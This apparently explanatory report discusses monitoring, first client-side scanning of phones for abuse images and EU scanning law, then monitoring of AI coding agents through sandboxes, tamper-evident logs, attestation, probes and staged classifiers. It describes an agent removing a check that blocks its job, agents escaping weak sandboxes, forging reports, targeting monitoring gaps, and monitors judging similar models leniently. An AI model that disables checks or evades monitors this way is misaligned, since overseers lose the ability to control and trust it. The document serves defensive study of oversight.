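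A warning can still fail without any tampering. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that many abused children don't report it, because of shame, fear or an abuser's control over them. Abelson and colleagues add that most threats to children come from people they know, including relatives, who may have access to the child's phone. An abusive parent could turn off a check that a stranger couldn't. Alerts to parents can also cause harm, for example by revealing that a child is gay. A designer therefore has to plan for cases where the phone's user and the person who controls its settings want different things.

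### Users who want to evade the check

When offenders share images with each other, both have a reason to defeat the check on their phones. Levy and Robinson concede that some will use modified apps, but they don't think this makes the check worthless, because it would be partly meant to catch less skilled offenders before they do something worse. They also expect services to combine it with other measures, such as restricting which strangers can contact children.

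Suppose the check catches 90% of known images sent through the official app, and modified apps skip it. If 20% of the images come from modified apps, the check catches 72% overall, and if 80% do, it catches 18%. Both rates are better than the server could achieve with encrypted photos. But the missed images would come disproportionately from the most determined offenders, and tools for evading a check tend to get easier to use once they exist. Abelson and colleagues also expect motivated groups to switch apps if only one app scans.

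Levy and Robinson argue more broadly that the harm is serious and that services would lose their most effective means of detecting it. In 2021 the main American clearinghouse received 29.4 million reports of suspected abuse. Many of these concerned images people had shared in disgust or as a bad joke. Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the clearinghouse that year and passed 20,038 to local police. British police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people for child abuse offences and protected over 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson say they can't tell how many of these outcomes resulted from the reports, so the figures are better evidence of the scale of the problem than of the value of scanning.

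Abelson and colleagues object mainly to scanning people whom nobody suspects. They compare it to a wiretap on the whole population, because it searches every phone without a warrant. They think scanning a suspect's phone under a court order would be more consistent with human-rights law, but installing a dormant scanner on everyone's phone would still create risks for everyone. If determined offenders can evade the check and innocent people can't, innocent people bear most of the loss of privacy.

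### Secret lists and outside attackers

An attacker might also misuse a check by sending a victim a picture that matches the list, to get the victim reported. This is possible with server scanning too, but Abelson and colleagues argue that having the program on phones makes such pictures easier to produce. Levy and Robinson reply that a moderator at the service, the clearinghouse and the national police each examine the report first, which should stop an innocent picture from causing an arrest. That safeguard doesn't protect the victim's privacy from the moderator, and it wouldn't help if the attacker sent a real illegal image.

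Another attacker could tamper with the list. A government might pressure the curator to add photos of a protest, and phones would then report people who had them. Users couldn't check the list for such additions, because publishing the illegal images on it would harm the victims and break the law. Even the hashes may be sensitive. Abelson and colleagues cite work that turned hashes from PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used system, into grey pictures of 26 by 26 pixels, which were sometimes enough to identify a person.

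Levy and Robinson propose a technical answer to the secrecy of the list:

1. The curators agree on a single list and publish a cryptographic hash of it.
2. Every phone or server refuses to compare photos with any list that doesn't have that hash.
3. An independent auditor with legal permission examines the images and confirms that they are all abuse material.

This would prevent a service from secretly giving one country a different list, and it improves on asking the public to trust the curator. It still depends on the auditor being honest and on the law continuing to require the same list. Abelson and colleagues are more worried about open expansion than secret changes. Cryptography would not prevent a new law from adding terrorist content to the list, or an update from extending the scanner from photos to text.

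The two papers differ partly in what they count as a risk of the technology. Levy and Robinson consider a particular service with particular safeguards, and argue that its designers can manage the risks. Abelson and colleagues ask what a government could do with the scanner once it is on every phone. Neither paper could settle by experiment whether the safeguards would survive political pressure, because that depends on institutions.

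Scanning software also gives outsiders another program to attack. From 2009, China required new computers to have a filter called Green Dam. It was advertised as a pornography filter, but it also reported certain political and religious phrases. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take control of the computer. Levy and Robinson answer that a modern service would maintain its scanner like the rest of its app, and that antivirus programs already have more access to a computer than a scanner would need. Such maintenance makes another Green Dam less likely on phones that still get updates, but many older Android phones no longer get them.

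### Apple's proposal and its withdrawal

In August 2021, Apple proposed to scan photos on its phones for known abuse images. The check would run only on photos that the user was backing up to Apple's iCloud service. Abelson and colleagues considered it a serious attempt by talented engineers, and its safeguards addressed several of the problems above:

- A hash went on the list only if child-protection organizations in two different countries had supplied it.
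- The phone couldn't tell whether a photo had matched. Cryptography allowed Apple's servers to find out only after an account had about thirty matches.
- Apple would then get low-resolution copies of those photos and compare them using a second, secret hash function.
- An Apple employee would look at them before anybody made a report.

The threshold of thirty protects well against accidental matches. If one innocent photo in a million matched, an account with 10,000 photos would have an average of 0.01 false matches, and the chance of thirty independent ones would be effectively zero. But matches from a burst of nearly identical photos wouldn't be independent, and a person sending matching pictures on purpose could easily reach thirty. The second hash function and the employee would have to handle those cases.

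Abelson and colleagues objected that Apple could reverse most of these protections. A government could demand a lower threshold or arrange for an allied country to submit the same hashes. The restriction to iCloud photos was also a software setting. An offender could avoid the check by turning off the backup, so the design was better at keeping illegal images off Apple's servers than at finding them on phones.

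Apple delayed the launch after researchers published their attacks on NeuralHash, and later withdrew the plan, as Tsai reported in December 2022. Apple kept the nudity warnings in a revised form. These are much easier to defend because they don't accuse anybody and most people who could disable them have little reason to.

### How good a phone's classifier has to be

Hash matching finds only images that a curator already has. Finding new images or grooming requires a classifier, and a phone has less memory and computing power to run one than a server does. Levy and Robinson accept that this will reduce accuracy. A server can also compare activity across many accounts, as spam filters do, whereas a phone normally has only its owner's data.

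The disadvantage varies with the task. A specialized classifier can match a general remote model on a narrow question, as Ba and colleagues' classifier did on toxic speech. When a judge has to interpret an agent's actions, a larger model can help a great deal, as it did in the experiments on hidden sabotage. A phone is therefore better suited to answering a narrow, fixed question than to making an open-ended judgment about intent.

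Encryption leaves the remote judge almost no readable content, so its balanced accuracy is close to 50% and even a mediocre classifier on the phone does better. But a classifier can beat the remote judge and still be too inaccurate to use for reporting people. Suppose one photo in 100,000 is illegal, and a phone's classifier catches 80% of illegal photos and wrongly flags one innocent photo in 1,000. Among a billion photos, it would catch 8,000 illegal ones and flag about a million innocent ones, so less than 1% of its reports would be correct.

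The same classifier might be acceptable for warnings. A phone that handled 20 photos a day would wrongly interrupt its user about once every 50 days, and the user could dismiss the warning without anyone else seeing the picture. If the phone reported photos automatically, each mistake would expose a private picture to a stranger. A larger model on a server could remove many of the false alarms, but the phone would have to send it the photos first.

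Scanning text has similar problems. Abelson and colleagues describe a police list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, including slang in several languages. Used on ordinary phones, the list would probably flag many hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Errors could also be worse for speakers of languages with little innocent text in the training data, and they could be harder to discover when the scanner runs on millions of separate phones.

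### European scanning law

The European Union does not generally require companies to scan private messages, but it has let them do so voluntarily under temporary exceptions to its rules on confidential communications. The previous exception expired on 3 April 2026, and companies had no specific legal basis for scanning until a new one replaced it in July, as CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains. The new exception lasts until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan on this basis, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

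*Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Because of the words "will be", the derogation doesn't cover client-side scanning of a photo that a phone is about to encrypt. It doesn't cover audio either. For other messages, a person has to confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it, and companies have to publish their technology's error rates. These rules fit the difference between hashes and classifiers, since false alarms are most likely with new material.

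Negotiators are still arguing about a permanent law, which its opponents call "Chat Control". The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reported that negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content. At least nine countries wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. According to leaked accounts of the talks, the European Parliament wanted searches to cover only known images and to target particular users, with a judge's approval. Parliament's position is closer to the kind of scanning Abelson and colleagues considered lawful.

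A later leak put the encryption exclusion in doubt. Reuter reported on 2 December 2026 that Ireland, which chairs the member states' side of the talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Breyer, who campaigns against the proposal, wrote in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers had just urged the EU to drop untargeted scanning altogether. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought this far from certain.

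### Agents that can change their own machine

Unlike the owner of a phone, an AI agent on a laptop doesn't physically hold the machine, but it can run commands with whatever permissions the developer has given it. If those include editing the harness's settings, stopping other programs or rewriting the log, the agent can disable a check without breaking into anything. It might do so without intending harm. An agent told to get a failing job to finish may remove a check that keeps blocking the job, as it would any other obstacle.

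A company can run the check on the same laptop as the agent but out of the agent's reach, because the agent doesn't own the machine. The agent can work under a restricted account or inside a sandbox, while the check runs outside with its own permissions. The check then keeps access to the full local record and gets some of the protection of a remote server. That protection fails if the agent escapes the sandbox, and in AISI's tests, recent models could sometimes escape a weak one without alerting the monitor. A check on the model's server is safer from commands run on the laptop, but it has no direct record of what a script does on the laptop.

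The company also has to prevent the agent, or another program, from changing a script between approval and use. At step 136 of the laptop example, the harness could do this in four steps:

1. It copies the script to a folder that the agent can't edit.
2. It calculates the copy's cryptographic hash.
3. The judge examines that copy and approves that hash.
4. The operating system runs the copy only if its hash is still the same.

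This binds the approval to the script's text. But the script may read a settings file or download more code when it runs, so its behaviour can change while its hash stays the same. The company would have to bind the approval to those files too, or stop the script from reaching the network.

An outside attacker who controls the laptop's update system could replace the harness, the check and the log at once, without going through the agent. French and Dutch police used this method against EncroChat, a phone network popular with drug dealers, by taking over its update server and sending users a doctored version of the app. Abelson and colleagues give this as an example of how a trusted part of a system can defeat the rest. Moving the check out of the agent's sandbox wouldn't prevent such an attack, because the update system has permission to change software both inside and outside the sandbox.

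### What trusted hardware can prove

A remote service can sometimes verify that a phone or laptop is running the right software. The usual starting point is secure boot. The device contains the manufacturer's public key, which can verify the manufacturer's signatures but can't create them. When the device starts, each program verifies the signature on the next one before running it, up to the operating system. If somebody has altered one of these programs, its signature no longer matches and the device won't run it.

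Secure boot protects the device but proves nothing to anyone elsewhere. For that, a protected chip keeps a running measurement of the software. Before each program starts, the chip combines its current value *r* with the program's hash *m* and hashes the result:

*r*(new) = H(*r*(old), *m*)

Software can add to this value but can't set it directly, so changing any program, or the order in which they start, changes the final value. The service can then use remote attestation:

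1. It sends the device a random number.
2. The chip signs the random number together with the measurement, using a secret key that should never leave the chip.
3. The service verifies that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the random number is the one it just sent, which rules out an old answer.
4. It compares the measurement with those of the software versions it accepts.

A valid answer proves that a chip with a trusted key reported this measurement after the service requested it. If the chip is sound, the device loaded the approved software. The service still has to assume that nobody has exploited a flaw in the software since it started. It also has to trust the manufacturer, because anybody who extracted a chip's key could sign false measurements.

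Attestation can restore the binding between checking a photo and sending it in a messaging app. Suppose one approved program both checks a photo and encrypts it, and the service delivers only messages that this program has signed. A user can then no longer give the check one photo and send another through the same app. Levy and Robinson expected that modifying an app on a modern, expensive phone without the service noticing might be difficult, but that a browser version would be trivial to modify. A service that accepts browsers and old phones therefore has a weak point. Refusing them would shut out people who can't afford a new phone or who prefer to run their own software.

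Attestation can prove which program recorded the evidence, but not that the program's input was complete. At step 137, a laptop could prove that it was running an approved, unaltered harness, but that harness would still miss the sync script's network connection. Similarly, an unaltered camera app can sign a photo of a screen showing a fake image. The service needs a separate way to determine what the program can't observe.

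Attestation also does not prove that the classifier was right. The hash of a classifier that misses 30% of violations is just as valid as the hash of a perfect one. A signed verdict of "safe" means that a particular classifier produced it, which is useful mainly if somebody has tested that exact version. Attestation of the child-protection list has the same limit, because a matching hash shows that every phone has the same list but not that the list contains only abuse images.

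### Private checks on a remote server

Confidential computing uses similar hardware to let the phone verify the server instead. The server runs the classifier in a protected area of memory that its operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The phone requests a signed measurement of the program, checks that it matches the approved one, and encrypts the photo so that only that program can decrypt it. The program returns a verdict and deletes the photo.

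This is an attractive compromise for a user who wants protection. The server can run a larger classifier than the phone and keep its list of hashes secret, while the company's staff can't look at the photo. It also suits private work data. The laptop could send the full record of step 137, including the customer lines that the privacy filter removed, to a judge whose operator couldn't read them. The user has to trust the hardware's maker instead of the operator, and rely on nobody finding a way to read the protected memory. The approved program must also not save or forward what it receives, which outsiders can confirm only if they can inspect its code.

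Running the check on a confidential server does much less to stop a user who wants to evade it. A modified app can send a harmless photo to the server and a different one to the recipient, just as it could if the check ran on the phone. To prevent this, the server would have to confirm that the encrypted message contains the photo it examined, either by encrypting the message itself or by decrypting it with the message's key. Both methods would give a machine outside the conversation access to the content of every message, and users' privacy would depend on that machine's hardware and on whoever decides which program it runs.

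## Dividing the check between the source and a remote judge

A confidential server can hide a photo from the company that checks it, but on a laptop or phone the best evidence and the best-protected judge are still in different places. A company can get some of the benefit of both by splitting the work. On the laptop, a combined design could run in five steps:

1. A recorder outside the agent's sandbox captures every tool call, its output and every network connection, before the privacy filter or the truncation removes anything.
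2. The recorder adds each entry to a log that the agent's account can't edit.
3. A fast check reads the full entries and holds any action that nobody could undo, such as an upload to an unfamiliar address.
4. Every few minutes, the laptop sends a short report with the check's verdicts, the step numbers behind them and a count of all steps so far.
5. The remote judge compares the report with evidence from other laptops. It fetches the original entries for anything suspicious, and for a random sample of everything else.

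At step 137, the recorder would capture the script's network connection, and the check would hold the upload. The report might contain only "step 137: customer data to outside address, held". That is hardly longer than the half-sentence about the sync script, but the remote judge can use it to find the original entry and the developer's request.

Anthropic uses short reports of this kind to find customers who misuse its models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation immediately after it responds. Claude reports whether the request might be harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the server has already processed the conversation and only has to add a short instruction and generate a few tokens.

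With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with 1% false alarms. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Self-assessment suits cases where the user is suspected of misuse. If the model might be misbehaving, its self-assessment has the same conflict of interest as an agent's summary of its own work.

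### Delay, bandwidth and privacy

Only some actions need to wait for a verdict. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, about the company's commercial monitor for coding agents, sorts harms by how quickly they happen and how hard they are to reverse. Leaking private data to the public internet needs a blocking check. If an agent exaggerates its research results, a stronger model can review them a few minutes later, and a reviewer can catch most insecure code before anyone merges it. In the combined design, the fast check handles the leak and the remote judge can assess the rest more slowly.

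Short reports also save a lot of bandwidth. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, each with a 2-megabyte transcript. Uploading every transcript would take 20 gigabytes. If 200 sessions contain violations, the source classifier from the 90-step log example would flag 356 sessions. Fetching those transcripts and 100 others chosen at random, plus a one-kilobyte report for every session, would take about 0.9 gigabytes, less than 5% of the full upload.

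However, the source check misses 40 violations, and a random 1% of sessions would contain only 0.4 of them on average. The company will probably find the others only if something else, such as a customer's complaint, later draws attention to them and the original entries still exist.

The company therefore also has to decide how long to keep the originals. If it deletes them after 30 days, it can't investigate an address that turns out months later to belong to a thief. But keeping every customer record for a year would create a tempting target for thieves. A compromise is to delete the full entries after a month or two but keep a list of the outside addresses each session contacted, which is small and contains much less private data.

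The company also has to decide where to keep the originals. If they stay on the laptop, the company's reviewers can't browse them casually, but a theft or disk failure could destroy them. Storing encrypted copies on a server protects against that loss but uses the full 20 gigabytes of bandwidth. The company could give the decryption key to a separate team and record each use, so that a reviewer needs a reason to open a session.

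### When a report doesn't arrive

A missing report could mean that the laptop lost its connection, the reporting program crashed, or someone stopped the program. If reports carry consecutive numbers and arrive on a schedule, the server can at least detect the gap.

When an agent's model runs on a server, a lost connection is often a poor explanation for missing reports. The harness has to contact the model's provider for every new step, so a laptop that keeps requesting steps while sending no reports is online. The provider can then withhold the next step until the reports resume. That wouldn't stop a script that is already running, so the laptop also needs a local rule that holds irreversible actions while the reporting program is down. Reversible actions, such as edits to project files, could continue and go into a later report. Without such an exception, developers would lose work every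 time the reporting program crashed, and they would soon ask for a way to turn it off.

### A log that reveals later changes

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let users edit or delete old ones. If the log is on the laptop, someone with full control of the machine might be able to edit or delete them anyway. A hash chain lets the remote judge detect such changes afterwards. Each entry's hash covers the entry's text and the previous hash, much as a protected chip measures a device's software.

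In a toy version, a number stands for the text of each entry. To get the next hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's number and keep the last three digits.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens the sync script | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. Script sends the customer file to an outside address | 905 | 7 × 412 + 905 = 3,789 | 789 |
| 3. All tests pass | 277 | 7 × 789 + 277 = 5,800 | 800 |

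The laptop sends the server the number of entries, 3, and the latest hash, 800. Later, an intruder changes the second entry to "script finishes normally", which has the number 318. The second hash becomes 202, because 7 × 412 + 318 = 3,202, and the third becomes 691. When the remote judge fetches the log and repeats the calculation, it gets 691 instead of 800. Anyone could find another entry that produces the same hash under this toy rule, but with a real cryptographic hash that is practically impossible.

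The intruder could also delete the third entry. The two remaining entries form a consistent chain that ends in 789, so the judge needs the server's count and latest hash to notice the deletion.

The chain alone gives no protection if the intruder controls the only copy, because they can recalculate every hash after the change. The latest hash must be stored somewhere they can't reach. Sending it to the server after every step takes little bandwidth, since 200 hashes of a common 32-byte type total 6.4 kilobytes. If the laptop sends a hash only every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite up to ten minutes of history unnoticed.

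The recorder digitally signs the count and the hash with a secret key to show that it produced them. This stops other programs from sending reports in its name, provided that the key is kept outside the agent's sandbox or, better, inside a protected chip.

None of this recovers lost evidence. The judge can detect that the log was altered, but it can't recover the second entry's original text from the hash. If the recorder had never captured the network connection, the second entry would have read only "sync script ran" from the start. The hashes would all match and the signature would be valid, because nobody altered the log after the recorder wrote it.

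Hash chains also make deletion for privacy awkward, because the chain can't be verified once an old entry's text is removed. The recorder can avoid this by hashing each entry separately and building the chain from those hashes. The company can then delete the text, keep its hash and still verify the order of the log. If the entry is short, such as a phone number, someone could recover it by hashing every possible number and looking for the match. To prevent this, the recorder needs to mix random data into the entry before hashing it, and the company needs to delete that data along with the text.

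### What tampering does to the earlier calculation

In the example of a log that keeps 90 of 200 steps, the source classifier had a balanced accuracy of 89% and the perfect remote judge 72.5%. The example assumed that nobody interfered with either. Suppose instead that tampering disables the source check in a share *t* of violating sessions. It then catches 80% × (1 − *t*) of violations and still passes 98% of clean sessions, so its balanced accuracy is

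[0.80 × (1 − *t*) + 0.98] / 2 = 0.89 − 0.40*t*

Setting this equal to 0.725 gives *t* = 0.165/0.40, or about 41%. The source check is better on this measure unless tampering succeeds in more than about 41% of violations. An ordinary user who wants the protection will never come close to that rate, but a determined offender with a modified app could easily exceed it.

At 25% tampering, the source check alone scores 79%. Adding the remote judge helps, but the size of the improvement depends on whether the tampering also affects the log.

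If the failures are independent:

1. The source check catches 80% × 75% = 60% of violations and misses 40%.
2. The log loses the evidence in 55% of violations.
3. Both fail in 40% × 55% = 22%, so the pair catches 78%.
4. The remote judge raises no false alarms, so the pair still passes 98% of clean sessions. Its balanced accuracy is (78 + 98)/2 = 88%.

If the tampering also destroys the log:

1. In 25% of violations, the pair catches nothing.
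2. In the other 75%, the source check misses 20% and the log loses the evidence in 55%. Both fail in 11% of these sessions, so the pair catches 89% of them.
3. Overall, the pair catches 75% × 89%, or about 67%.
4. Its balanced accuracy is (67 + 98)/2, or about 82%.

The remote judge therefore adds about nine percentage points when its log is safe from the intruder and only about three when it isn't. A company that already has both checks may gain more by moving the log out of the intruder's reach than by improving either judge.

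Investigating missing reports can recover some of the difference. Suppose the company investigates every session whose reports stop, and reports also stop innocently in 1% of clean sessions. If tampering always stops the reports, the pair catches the 25% it was losing, and its balanced accuracy rises from 82% to about 94%, with roughly one extra false alarm per 100 clean sessions. But an intruder who can forge an all-clear report won't leave a gap. If half of the intruders who tamper with the check do that, balanced accuracy rises only to 88%. Keeping the signing key out of the agent's reach helps prevent this loss by making reports harder to forge.

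The remote judge can also fetch the originals of flagged sessions and clear the false alarms. This raises balanced accuracy by only one point, because the false-alarm rate was already 2%, but across 10,000 sessions it saves people from investigating 196 harmless sessions.

### Cheap checks inside the model

The fast check has to use little enough compute to run on everything. Activation probes add almost no compute because the model has already calculated the numbers they read. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a probe on one open-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Only whoever runs the model can use a probe, which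 for most agents means the provider. The probe therefore sits close to the source of the model's reasoning, where someone who controls the laptop can't reach it.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines the scores of individual tokens. They trained probes on short prompts to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the probes on new data, including long prompts, most of which exceeded 900,000 tokens. The weighted error in the last column combines all their tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

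| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| DeepMind's selected probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

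The linear probe averages over the whole prompt, so a harmful request of 100 tokens has almost no effect on an average over 900,000 tokens. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the harmless tokens still outweigh the harmful ones. The selected probe calculates a weighted average for every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short harmful passage can stand out however much text surrounds it.

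Taking the highest score also gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried caught every very long attack but flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked well, but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it would be risky to use alone against people trying to avoid detection. The language models in this comparison are old, and a current one might outperform the probe by more.

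DeepMind's remedy is to use the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and send the cases in between to a language model. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Referring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide and overlapped. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

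### Several stages of checking

Anthropic's system also starts with a probe, but the probe never refuses anything by itself. Cunningham and colleagues built the system to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads every exchange while Claude is writing. If its score, smoothed over neighbouring tokens, passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the final score gives the probe's and classifier's scores almost equal weight. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

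Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, of which this was the last, by paying people to attack each one. An attack was high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | High-risk attacks found per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
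| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and the answer together roughly halved the rate of successful attacks, because an answer can look harmless without the request that prompted it. That gain came from better evidence, whereas the later designs mostly save money. The final design costs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier, but it isn't clearly safer. Testers found one high-risk attack in about 198,000 attempts. At the two-classifier design's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be luck.

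There is better evidence that the probe and the classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 earlier attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This matters because, as the calculation with tampering showed, a second check adds most when it fails on different cases from the first.

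Apollo Research's monitor applies the same idea to individual actions. Fixed rules approve or deny 55% of the actions in the company's own traffic. A cheap language model reads the rest and escalates about 6% of all actions to a stronger one, which makes the final decision. As in auto mode's two stages, the cheap model leans towards escalating. The monitor blocks fewer than one action in 1,000.

| Setting | Severe failures caught | Added cost | Added delay |
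|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 92.9% | 3–5% | 6–8% |
| Lite | 88.4% | 1–3% | 8–12% |

The cost and delay are relative to running the agent without a monitor. The default setting blocked none of the harmless actions in the test, and Lite blocked fewer than 1%. Apollo Research sells the monitor and built the test by inserting failures into real sessions. It also chose the models and thresholds that did best on its evaluations, so customers will probably see somewhat worse results on their own traffic.

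A company without access to a model's internal state can start with classifiers that run on ordinary processors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes such a system, which escalates a case when the early classifier's score is borderline. Escalating a wider band of scores takes more compute and should miss less, but on four of five kinds of content it changed the F1 score by only a few thousandths. On toxic text, the classifier's threshold was far from the middle of its scale, so the wider band sent most samples to the last stage and raised the average delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds. A company therefore has to test the width of the band on its own data.

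Staging matters most when the last judge is expensive. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* gives the cost of a verdict on an agent's transcript as $0.044 for a pair of cheap models and $0.89 for three strong ones. At those prices, the strong models would cost $8,900 a day to judge all 10,000 sessions. Judging only the 356 flagged sessions would cost $317, but the 40 violations that the source check missed would never reach the strong models.

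### Warnings before a run ends

A cheap monitor could also follow a run as it unfolds and warn that it is heading for trouble. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained one from nothing more than the logs of past runs and whether each had succeeded. The monitor works in three stages:

1. A fixed program extracts the action, the tool's output and a few other fields from each step.
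2. A small neural network sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 categories, which it has learned because they help predict failure.
3. A second small network updates a running estimate of the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps, and issues a warning when the risk passes a threshold.

No language model runs during monitoring, so this could plausibly work on a laptop. In one customer-service run that failed at step 20, the first warning came at step 13.

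On four sets of agent tasks, PrefixGuard caught an average of 56.1% to 93.0% of failing runs, with a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 10% of successful ones. It ranked risky moments better than older monitoring methods in all 24 settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, asked to judge unfinished runs without any training on the task, did far worse. But a false-alarm target of 10% is high. A company with 10,000 successful sessions a day would get about 1,000 false warnings a day, which might be acceptable for triggering a closer automated check but not for stopping the agent.

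For a safety check, the more serious limit is that PrefixGuard learned to predict failure at the task, and an agent can complete its task while breaking the rules. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail customer-service runs against five rules, such as refunding only to an approved payment method:

| | Broke a rule | No violation found |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 21 | 244 |
| Task failed | 19 | 75 |

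Even a monitor that predicted task failure perfectly would catch only 19 of the 40 runs that broke a rule, and would flag 75 of the other 319. Its balanced accuracy as a check for violations would be about 62%. It would miss the sync script at step 137, for example, because the tests passed and the task succeeded.

Huang and colleagues instead found the violations by turning the learned categories into a map of the paths that runs take, attaching the five written rules to it, and confirming each suspected violation in the original log. With 16 categories, each step needs four bits, so a 200-step run fits in 100 bytes. The maps kept about 91% of the neural monitor's score for ranking risk. But the categories preserve what predicts failure, so a remote judge with only those 100 bytes could not check a refund's destination, for which Huang and colleagues needed the actual tool calls.

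Huang and colleagues also trained and tested PrefixGuard on random splits of the same sets of tasks. They have not measured how well it works on unfamiliar tasks or agents, and a company deploying a new agent would have both.

### Testing the whole path

Testing the judge alone can't show whether a combined design works, because evidence can disappear at any stage before or after the judge. Testers can instead insert known violations at the source and follow them through to a human decision. On the laptop, they would have a real agent run a script that sends invented customer records to an outside address that the company secretly owns. The security team's leaders need a private list of the tests so they can call off a response, but nothing in the record should identify a test to the judge.

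Suppose the company inserts 200 such cases:

| Stage | Cases remaining | Share surviving this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted at the source | 200 | |
| Captured in the log | 180 | 90% |
| Delivered to the remote judge with the evidence intact | 171 | 95% |
| Flagged by the judge | 137 | 80% |
| Sent to a human reviewer after later filters | 96 | 70% |
| Escalated by the reviewer | 72 | 75% |

If the company published only the judge's result, outsiders would read that its monitoring catches 80% of attacks. The whole path catches 36%, and the table shows where the other 64% were lost. The filters after the judge lose 41 cases, more than any other stage, so improving the judge first would be a mistake. With 200 cases, the 36% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

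AI companies have published only parts of such a table. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how developers monitor the agents they use internally. It found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks but not how many of those attacks get through later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees have flagged independently. That is reassuring only if employees notice subtle cases, and obvious ones are probably overrepresented among those they flag. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about this kind of monitoring.

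GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of test attacks that reach human review;
3. report the share of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the test attacks resemble the ones a real misaligned model might attempt.

The calculation should also include coverage. A gap like the one in OpenAI's monitoring of Codex, which left about 10% of eligible traffic unread, would lower the 36% to about 32% if attacks were equally likely everywhere. An agent that learned about the gap could put all its attacks there, which would bring the figure close to zero. A single average across all deployments could hide this, so it is better to report each type separately.

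An average is also a poor guide to delay. If half the alerts arrive within a minute and the other half take two days because they were sent on a Friday evening, the average is about one day, which describes neither group. A company could report the median and the slowest tenth. It should also test what happens when reports stop, by switching off the source check on a few laptops without warning and timing how long anyone takes to notice.

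The fifth recommendation is the hardest to meet. GovAI notes that the survival figures are informative only if the test attacks resemble real ones, and the wide range of miss rates that AISI found for a single monitor shows how much this resemblance matters. Nobody has a representative collection of attacks by misaligned models. Testers can still report results separately for blatant, subtle and gradual attacks, so that many easy cases don't hide failures on the difficult ones.

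In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed six monitoring claims. Planted cases can test the first two, coverage and capability, but not the third, trust. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and such a monitor might flag every planted case but judge a real one more leniently when it comes from a model like itself. The proposal focuses on whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor and disclose the incident properly, and it deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking.

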